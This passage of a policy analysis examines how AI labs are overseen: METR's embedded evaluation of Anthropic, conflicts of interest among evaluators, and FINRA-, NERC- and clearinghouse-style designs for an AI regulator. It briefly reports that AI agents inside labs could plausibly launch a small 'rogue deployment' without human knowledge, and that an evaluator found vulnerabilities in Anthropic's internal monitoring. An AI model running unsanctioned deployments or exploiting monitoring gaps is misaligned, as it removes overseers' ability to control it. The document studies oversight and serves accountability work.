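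METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had achieved between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen before and after October 2025:

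| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate 1.1 times the old one would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, so the result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

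METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and described this estimate as substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress had exactly doubled, the estimate would imply a rate without AI of about 1.2 times the old one.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement was not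 false, but it left out how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The finding about the threshold was a weaker test of METR's willingness to publish bad news about Anthropic than the timing suggests, because investors might welcome news that a company's products were improving twice as fast.

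### Access without public evidence

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and someone who worries about rapid AI progress might not want Anthropic's competitors to learn its methods. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning without the evidence, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

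The assessment began two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. The October terms limit redaction to narrower categories, so the public should be able to read more. Those categories still include details of model architecture, which a report on AI research may need to discuss.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the general problem of making sure that access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

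Repeatable tests are easier to design for some questions than others. METR reported that in March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI. The labs can reproduce such attacks, fix the flaws and invite the evaluator to try again. An estimate of how much AI has accelerated research requires far more judgment, so readers have to trust the people who made it more.

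### Job offers and rival shareholders

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 gives readers too little reason for that trust. His best example is that the checklist asks only about people who work for a lab and an evaluator at the same time, so it misses someone who left the lab last month or hopes to join it next month. He points out that METR answered "No" to this question even though one member of its team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. He also identifies a contributor to METR's May report who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered. The report's checklist did not mention this.

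Section 2.4 of AEF-1 answers part of this charge, because it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and a job negotiation is plainly one. Bak-Coleman's source for the negotiation is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR did not hide it. But the checklist did not show it, and a less candid evaluator could have answered every specific question truthfully without mentioning the negotiation.

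A simple remedy is to copy scientific journals such as *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could include the same question and add one about pending job offers. A complete ban on recent lab employees would have a bigger downside, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at a lab. OpenAI's protocols for its own assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the industry might accept stricter rules.

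Another gap is that Section 2.2 forbids control by the lab under evaluation but does not mention control by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman is right about the text, though he acknowledges that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An evaluator could therefore have ties to both the lab it examines and that lab's main competitor, and AEF-1 would mostly just require it to disclose them.

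Medical bodies go further in similar cases. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug join a discussion of treatment guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations.

### Friends and funders

Gyges attacks METR more broadly in an essay published four days after Altman's pledge. He argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to monitor it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

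METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges believes the same rule would disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

AEF-1 has no equivalent rule in the clauses that Bak-Coleman examines. He says its specific questions would miss a sibling's shares in the lab, for example. A close friendship could fall under the general duty to disclose, but only if the evaluator decided it was relevant, and the evaluator could continue after disclosing it. Bak-Coleman notes that METR has a somewhat stricter policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks METR would fail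 this test. Reasonable people could disagree, which is a good reason for someone other than METR to apply the test.

METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. An evaluator cannot test a private model without running it, so it can hardly avoid accepting tokens for the test itself, but tokens for unrelated research are closer to a gift. Neither seems to amount to the financial control that section 2.2 forbids, unless an evaluator could not survive without the tokens.

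Gyges also examines where METR's donors get their money. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR emerged from. METR has mostly ended that relationship, but it received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits he cannot prove it.

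Bak-Coleman finds the same pattern across the Forum. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He compares this to oil companies paying environmental inspectors through a foundation. Section 2.2 does not cover such cases because a donor who owns shares in a lab is not the lab. He also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

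None of this shows that a donor has changed a finding. METR may also be less financially dependent than critics suggest. It reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so its survival is unlikely to depend on one $10 million grant. But if many evaluators share the same few funders, twelve organisations may offer less variety of opinion than readers might expect. Requiring evaluators to name their major donors, and those donors' holdings in AI companies, would at least let readers judge for themselves.

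Gyges wrote that METR had about 35 employees, a small fraction of whom worked directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employed thousands. The autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks. That was enough to investigate one well-defined question, but far too little to supervise the company continuously, as a resident supervisor does at a bank.

The evaluators concede some of this. After Bak-Coleman published his first essay, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1, which prompted his second essay. The Forum's letter says that embedded evaluation should complement other oversight, not replace it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had already said, some time before Gyges wrote, that METR did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. This makes METR look more honest than Gyges suggests, but it also supports his objection to Amodei's comparison with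 banking. Bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

### The next invitation

The hardest of Bak-Coleman's charges for any standard to address is that evaluators want to be invited back. METR confirmed in its May report that this had affected its work. It said it had let companies withdraw silently from the pilot because it depends on strong working relationships with them. It had also challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

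METR stood by the report's conclusions. It had found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. That finding was unflattering to the industry. The pressure seems to have influenced METR's conclusions less than its omissions, which readers cannot easily notice.

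The fourth condition in the Forum's letter deals with retaliation, but a lab could still punish an evaluator by letting its agreement expire, even while praising its work. Every evaluator that hopes to return therefore has an incentive to please the lab, and disclosing this conflict of interest would not help much because they all share it. Central assignment of evaluators would remove much of that incentive.

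METR already has some of the reach of a central evaluator, though it wasn't designed as one. It works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and has handled confidential information from Google and Meta. This access could help it compare the companies, but it also makes METR a target for hackers, much like the federal review. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and later searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A more successful attack might persuade several labs at once to stop giving outsiders access.

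## A self-regulatory body on the model of FINRA

Embedded evaluators stay in a lab only as long as the lab wants them. In summer 2026, several AI industry leaders and the US Treasury Secretary backed a more permanent arrangement, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO is a private body, supervised by a government agency, that writes and enforces rules for the industry that pays for it. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

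### How FINRA works under the SEC

FINRA is legally a private nonprofit company. It oversees more than 3,200 firms that trade securities for customers, and those firms fund it. Congress has generally required such firms to join a self-regulatory organization since 1983, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner essay by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy. FINRA's staff write rules, inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion usually ends its business.

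The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. FINRA sends each proposed rule to the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects the rule. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

This arrangement lets a regulator pay more than the civil service does and change its rules faster than Congress can change laws. A City Journal defence of self-regulation relies on the second point, quoting an argument that regulations become outdated faster than the technology they cover. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies' rules. It predicts that SROs will become one of the main ways the United States governs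 AI in the near term.

### What Google and Hassabis proposed

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, argued for an AI version of FINRA in the legal publication *Lawfare*. Google adopted the idea in June, and its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

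Hassabis wants a "Standards Body" with enough money, mostly from industry, to hire leading researchers and run large tests. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on matters of national security. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and check whether AI agents deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would develop them in consultation with the AI labs, but eventually it would write its own and keep them secret so that the labs could not train for them.

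Labs would at first share models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved effective, a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy the model in the United States. Hassabis also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

Google's version is more cautious:

| | Hassabis | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
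| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent directors and industry representatives |
| Which models count | Those that reach thresholds on the body's own benchmarks | Initially those trained with 10^26 operations, later those with dangerous capabilities |
| Check before release | The body tests the model | The lab attests that it followed its own published safety framework |
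| Regular audits | Outside auditors may help with assessments | Annual audits of procedures, by auditors under contract to the lab |
| Later stage | Models must pass to enter the US market | Outside auditors could test models against common standards |

Neither document guarantees the independent members a majority, but Hassabis told Axios that he wanted such a guarantee. He also said that the independent members should include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

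FARO's first audits would be weak. The lab would choose the auditor, who would read a predefined set of documents. The lab could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to FARO. Such an audit could establish that a lab had followed its own safety framework, but not that the framework was good. Walker (2026), the Google executive who introduced the paper, described the audits as voluntary.

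Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Under Google's plan, FARO would deal with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while other laws, some of them new, would cover matters such as chatbots' effects on children. That division is defensible, since an expert on pathogens has no special knowledge of children. But a company that expects FARO to regulate it has an obvious interest in keeping FARO's remit narrow.

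Hassabis's review period of "up to 30 days" has a maximum but no minimum, so a lab could hand over a model two days before launch and still comply. A minimum would be more useful to the testers.

### Who would belong and who would govern

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) specifies many of the details that Google and Hassabis leave open. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) would have to join. Only a handful of models on the market exceed that threshold. It measures the size of the training run rather than danger directly, so Thomas wants a capability test to replace it eventually.

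The supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. A low threshold would impose costs on small competitors, while a high one would keep them from voting on the rules. Hassabis would let the body choose its own benchmarks, which is riskier if labs have much influence on the board.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Members would elect the industry governors jointly, since a seat for every firm would make the board too large and give each firm its own representative. The industry is so small, however, that a few labs could control the elections. If there were five members and a simple majority filled each seat, three labs voting together could choose every industry governor. Some labs also have financial ties to each other, such as Google's investment in Anthropic. Thomas relies on the independent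 majority to outvote such blocs.

He would fill each independent seat in four steps:

1. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate to the board.
2. A majority of the industry governors approves the candidate.
3. A majority of the sitting independent governors also approves.
4. The supervisor may veto the choice, but does not have to confirm it.

For the first board, Congress would name the independent governors in the law or set up a selection committee. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Because they would approve rules and decide disputes, Thomas would prefer people with good judgment and experience of confronting powerful companies. He doesn't think they need to be eminent scientists.

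The double approval is meant to produce governors whom both sides respect, but it gives the labs a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block a candidate by voting no. A sitting governor who wanted a second term would need the labs' approval, much as an embedded evaluator needs a lab to invite it back. Congress could reduce the pressure to please the labs by allowing only one term. It could also drop the industry's vote and let the labs object publicly to a candidate instead.

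### Rules, examinations and money

An SRO that opposed regulation could write only minimal rules. Thomas proposes letting the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate. Labs would usually rather write the rule themselves, so this threat should push them to write an adequate one. To stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over, the law would limit the subjects the supervisor could address and require it to give reasons for its decisions. Companies could challenge those decisions in court.

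The SRO's examiners would audit a lab's work from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if the lab intended to use them only internally. This goes well beyond Hassabis's proposal, which concerns models intended for public release. The staff who design the tests would be separate from those who enforce the results.

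If a lab contested a finding, the lab and the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy. The few disputes that remained would go to a formal hearing, and the lab could then appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions, and could act on its own if the SRO did nothing. It could also punish the SRO for neglecting its duties.

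Thomas expects competition to help, because each lab wants its rivals examined. That seems likely when a rule burdens one lab more than another, but less so when all the labs dislike a rule, such as a long delay before release, and would all benefit if nobody enforced it.

Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate, and the supervisor would approve the budget. If these companies sold $300 billion of computing in a year and the rate were 0.1%, the SRO would receive $300 million. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the SRO could employ 200 and have $100 million left for everything else, including computing for tests.

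A compulsory levy protects the SRO better than a membership fee because no lab could cut its contribution after a bad report. But some of the largest computing providers, including Google, also build frontier models. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, there may be no sale to tax. The law would have to assign a value to that computing, or the levy would favour labs that own their machines.

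Thomas also wants each lab to appoint safety officers, who would meet in a standing committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The officers might need an SRO licence to approve evaluations. The licence would make them personally accountable, and they could take it to another employer if they came into conflict with their own.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Foreign labs would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them or sit on the board. Thomas argues that their staff could not get the security clearances some tests require, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign lab's closed model only after the SRO had certified the American version.

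Open-weight models are harder to supervise because anyone can download and alter them. Thomas proposes that the supervisor test them at public expense and keep a register of those it clears. A business could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. Thomas acknowledges that these rules would constrain most large companies but few determined individuals.

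A country could also build a dangerous model for its own army and never seek American customers. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, points out that control over access to the US market would give the regulator no leverage over that country. Google and Thomas both hope that governments will eventually recognise one another's tests. Mutual recognition would spare labs from repeating tests in every country, but it would not bring military models into the system.

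### Why the government must approve the rules

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. An AI SRO could therefore draft rules, but its supervisor would have to approve them before they took effect.

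Courts have disagreed about whether the supervisor must also be able to rewrite the rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority for horse racing and let the Federal Trade Commission reject its rules only if they conflicted with the law. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress responded by giving the commission power to change the rules. Thomas therefore gives the supervisor the power to change rules, although the SEC rarely uses its own.

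Enforcement raises the same issue. In 2024 another appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case, and FINRA changed its procedure. According to Hoefer's Washington Examiner essay, a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. He concludes that an AI body should be able to test models and recommend action, but that a federal agency should review serious penalties before they take effect.

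Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's staff exercise significant federal power without a valid appointment, a problem that government approval might not cure. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people with such power to be appointed by the President or in another way the clause permits. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that has made this argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The obvious reply is that FINRA's staff hold no federal office, because they work for a private company whose decisions the SEC can overturn.

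These doctrines create a problem for Thomas's design. He argues that *Trump v. Slaughter* has left every possible supervisor under the President's control, and that a board the President cannot dismiss is the best remaining protection. But the more freely the board can act, the easier it is to argue that Congress has given government power to private people. Giving the supervisor more control makes the body easier to defend in court, but also more exposed to pressure from the White House. Kevin Frazier, who proposed the 2023 benchmarking consortium, has written a paper on whether an AI version of FINRA would survive these challenges (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026)).

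### The White House draft

Officials had been divided over AI oversight since the spring. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* describes a split in May between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who saw Anthropic's Mythos model as a national security emergency, and David Sacks, who worried that even voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

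The improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June gave both sides a reason to want clearer rules. On 17 July, three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it, according to the version of the report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test, or what role the SEC would have.

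Hassabis had sought support for his plan in advance. He told Axios that the administration's reaction was very positive and that he wanted the body working before the end of the year. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the plan thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. Kahn reported that even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Support from almost every company the body would regulate makes it easier to set up, but is also a reason to look closely at who writes its charter.

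The SEC was an odd choice. It has more experience supervising SROs than any other agency, but it cannot evaluate a model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. Thomas would instead build a supervisor in the Commerce Department around CAISI's testing staff.

Officials had been circulating a draft executive order for an AI SRO, but the plan stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September Trump issued a different order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the White House announced its voluntary accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By early December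 there was no public sign that Trump had signed the draft or that anyone had set up the body. The main proposals in Congress would create a government regulator instead.

An executive order could not have made membership compulsory or the rules binding, because that would take an act of Congress. Thomas thinks the President could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among labs and protect it from antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from labs that followed the agreed standards.

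### FINRA's record

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The rule behind this public majority followed the SEC's 1996 censure of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, over which dealers had too much influence. The association had failed to police dealers who kept trading costs artificially high on the Nasdaq stock market.

FINRA has now asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority, which would reverse those safeguards, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a blog post from November. If the SEC agrees, the best-known model for an AI regulator will lose the feature Thomas considers a main defence against capture. An AI law would therefore need to require an independent majority, so that the SRO and a friendly supervisor could not remove it.

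Critics also say FINRA punishes large firms too lightly. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, Kahn reports. FINRA's largest fine up to 2021 was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood, which had revenue of about $1.8 billion that year. A similar fine would matter little to a leading AI lab, which could lose far more money from a month's delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect.

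The most specific complaint is that FINRA did not label any brokerage "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so. The label would warn investors about high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory action and brokers' past employers, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

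This isn't conclusive, because the consultancy earns money from disputes with brokers, and the procedure gives a firm time to challenge the label or avoid it by dismissing risky staff. Even so, a year without a case suggests that FINRA was slow to act. Outsiders could discover this only because the complaints were public. If an AI regulator kept its audit reports confidential, as Google proposes, outsiders couldn't make a similar list of labs it should have punished.

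Defenders answer that government agencies can be captured too, and that the supervisor provides a second check. Hoefer accepts that the risk of capture is greater in AI, where an SRO might begin with a handful of members instead of thousands. He would keep members from setting the threshold for membership and make federal review an effective check. The scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

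The small number of labs probably matters more than Hoefer allows. When FINRA expels a brokerage, customers can move their accounts to one of the 3,200 others. An AI SRO that suspended a leading lab's model would interrupt the work of millions of people and perhaps of the government, and the lab would know this when it negotiated.

### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a useful second comparison because it regulates an industry whose failures can harm people who never chose the supplier. Its standards were still voluntary in 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress passed a law that provided for binding standards under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the first took effect in 2007.

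NERC is in some ways better insulated from its industry than FINRA is. Its outside trustees cannot have ties to the industry, and most of its money comes from a charge based on electricity use, which utilities pass on to consumers, similar to the levy Thomas proposes. But industry specialists largely draft its standards, and the industry votes on them. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to address a subject, but it can't write the standard itself.

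Two episodes show how much depends on whether FERC orders NERC to propose a standard. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. By contrast, after cold weather froze power plants in Texas and the Southwest in 2011, investigators recommended better protection against the cold, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people. FERC approved the first binding cold-weather standards that August.

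NERC had begun work on those standards before the 2021 storm, and they might not have prevented the disaster, because much of the trouble came from gas wells and pipelines, over which NERC had no authority. But the contrast supports Thomas's case for giving the supervisor deadlines and the power to write a rule itself. It also shows those powers achieve little if the supervisor doesn't use them for ten years.

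NERC has also had trouble deciding what to disclose about penalties. In 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity rules but withheld the utility's name, partly because details could help attackers. Reporters soon identified the company as Duke Energy. An AI regulator would face the same conflict between disclosure and security when it penalized a lab with weak security. It could wait until the flaw was fixed, then publish the lab's name and the penalty.

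### Voluntary rules and financial crises

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research nonprofit, understands why Hassabis wants to begin with voluntary reviews. But he says there must be a clear and precise plan for making them mandatory, Kahn reports. He also wants independent auditors to check whether labs meet the standards. Hassabis would make the reviews compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust". He doesn't say who would decide that or by when, so a lab that disliked the tests could keep arguing that they weren't ready.

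Hoefer thinks a voluntary start is sensible because AI testing is immature, and notes that brokers had self-regulatory organizations for decades before Congress made membership generally compulsory. A law could satisfy both men by making reviews compulsory from a set date that Congress could postpone. If Congress then did nothing, testing would become mandatory, whereas under Hassabis's plan it would stay voluntary.

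The SEC's experience with voluntary supervision is a warning about the interim. From 2004 it supervised the parent companies of Wall Street's largest investment banks under a programme they could join or leave at will. By September 2008 Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had needed buyers. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said recent months had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The banks had many other problems, but a supervisor they could leave was badly placed to force them to take fewer risks.

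Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (2026) that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation, but public oversight has to take the lead. He worries that policymakers could otherwise lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The fraud of the financier Bernard Madoff, which collapsed in December 2008, gives his argument some support. FINRA and its predecessor had inspected Madoff's brokerage, but he ran the fraud through an investment advice business that FINRA had no authority to regulate. An AI SRO would have similar limits. It might certify a model but have no power over a hospital or an army that used it badly. Public oversight can also fail, though. The SEC missed the fraud even though it could investigate both of Madoff's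 businesses and had received detailed warnings.

### Splitting the body in three

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could work but doubt that a well-balanced board is enough. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. The three warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. For example, a governor might join as a professor and later consult for a company that depends on the labs, yet still count toward the board's public majority.

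They would therefore separate three functions and their funding from the start:

- **Specifications.** A body with no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Infrastructure.** Labs would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Public-interest institutions would run the tests. RAND could contribute its experience of classified research and CDT its knowledge of civil rights, and together they could coordinate other evaluators.

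This would let labs contribute what they have most of, money and engineers, without paying the people who decide what counts as a pass. It would also avoid the conflict of interest in industry funding that discredited credit-rating agencies in 2008. It would address the Federation of American Scientists' complaint about the June executive order, because whoever wrote a standard would no longer be the only one able to notice its flaws.

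The separation would be less complete in practice. Testing tools can influence results, since coding scores vary with the software used to run the tests, and MLCommons has AI developers among its members. The evaluators would also need their own funding, and neither governments nor donors with AI investments are neutral. Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a neutral funder large enough to pay for the standards, and finding one is the hardest part of their plan.

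Their other proposals would strengthen any version of the body. Labs would commit money and access together for several years, including to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would help most if the law enforced it, since a lab facing a very bad report might prefer to break a contract. The body would also agree in advance on who sees what: the public would get ratings, the lab confidential findings and the government classified details. Neither Hassabis nor Thomas requires the body to publish its test results, so this would fill an important gap.

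Nguyen and colleagues also think the science is too immature to certify that a model is safe. They would instead certify a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring, and state openly that early test results deserve only provisional confidence. That is more honest than a simple pass, but it fits awkwardly with Hassabis's plan to keep models off the market until they pass, because a regulator that blocks a product needs a result firm enough to defend in court.

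Finally, they would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for tests of privacy and other rights. Google hopes that foreign governments will automatically accept models that FARO has verified. Those governments have little reason to do so if American companies pay for the tests, Americans fill the board and the reports stay secret.

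## A clearinghouse that assigns and pays the auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a nonprofit that would assign and pay private auditors, so labs could no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. The auditors would write and run the tests, whereas a self-regulatory body would write its own tests and run many of them. The proposal appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), and the federation also included it in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

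The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from labs, match labs with auditors and publish the results. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have the final say over the clearinghouse's rules and standards. Labs would join voluntarily, and the clearinghouse could not fine them or stop a release.

### One audit from application to report

Suppose a lab wants an independent check of a new model's safeguards against biological misuse before releasing it. The audit would go roughly like this:

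1. CAISI approves standards for this kind of audit, including how much access to the lab an auditor needs. The clearinghouse accredits auditors who can meet them, in tiers that reflect their capacity and specialities.
2. The lab applies and says how thorough an audit it wants. The tiers would follow four "AI Assurance Levels" that a group of researchers proposed in January 2026.
3. The lab pays a fee into a common fund. A schedule sets the amount according to the lab's revenue, its research budget, the size of the model and the level of assurance.
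4. The clearinghouse excludes auditors with conflicts of interest and picks one of the rest by lottery or rota. Its staff have no discretion over the choice.
5. The auditor does the work, and the clearinghouse pays it from the fund.
6. The clearinghouse publishes a redacted result and gives authorised regulators more detail.

The auditor's pay would depend on the work, not on how much the lab paid the clearinghouse. A large lab might pay $3 million for an audit that a university group would get free under a fee waiver, and the auditor would earn the same for either.

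Garcia and Siegel Singh suggest drawing auditors' names without replacement to stop labs from shopping for a lenient one. No auditor would get a second assignment until everyone on the list has had one. This spreads the work evenly, but it makes the draw predictable when the list is short. If four auditors are competent to assess biological risks and three have had their turn, everyone knows who comes next, and a lab that prefers the fourth can apply then. Reshuffling the list before it runs out would make this harder.

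The plan is inconsistent about what the clearinghouse would publish. In most of the text, the clearinghouse keeps a public collection of redacted audit results, but a table of its functions mentions only "aggregate anonymized results". Customers could compare labs if they had individual reports, but from aggregate figures they might learn only that, for example, two out of nine audits had found serious problems.

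### The auditor's incentive

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it or leave it out. If he leaves it out, someone may discover the omission. If he reports it, the client may hire someone else next time. An auditor who cares only about money will report truthfully when

p × F > q × V

where p is the chance that someone catches a false report, F is the penalty, q is the chance that an honest report loses the client, and V is the value of that client's future business.

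Take an auditor who makes a profit of $1 million a year from one lab and hopes to keep the work for five years, so that V is $5 million. He thinks a harsh report has a 40% chance of losing him the lab. A false report has a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost him $10 million in lost accreditation and other business. These figures are invented, but they show how the arrangements differ:

| Arrangement | Expected cost of a false report | Expected cost of an honest report |
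|---|---|---|
| Lab chooses the auditor | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | 40% × $5m = $2m |
| Lab chooses, and someone rechecks a share of audits | 15% × $10m = $1.5m | $2m |
| Clearinghouse assigns the auditor | $0.5m | $0 |
| Clearinghouse assigns and rechecks | $1.5m | $0 |

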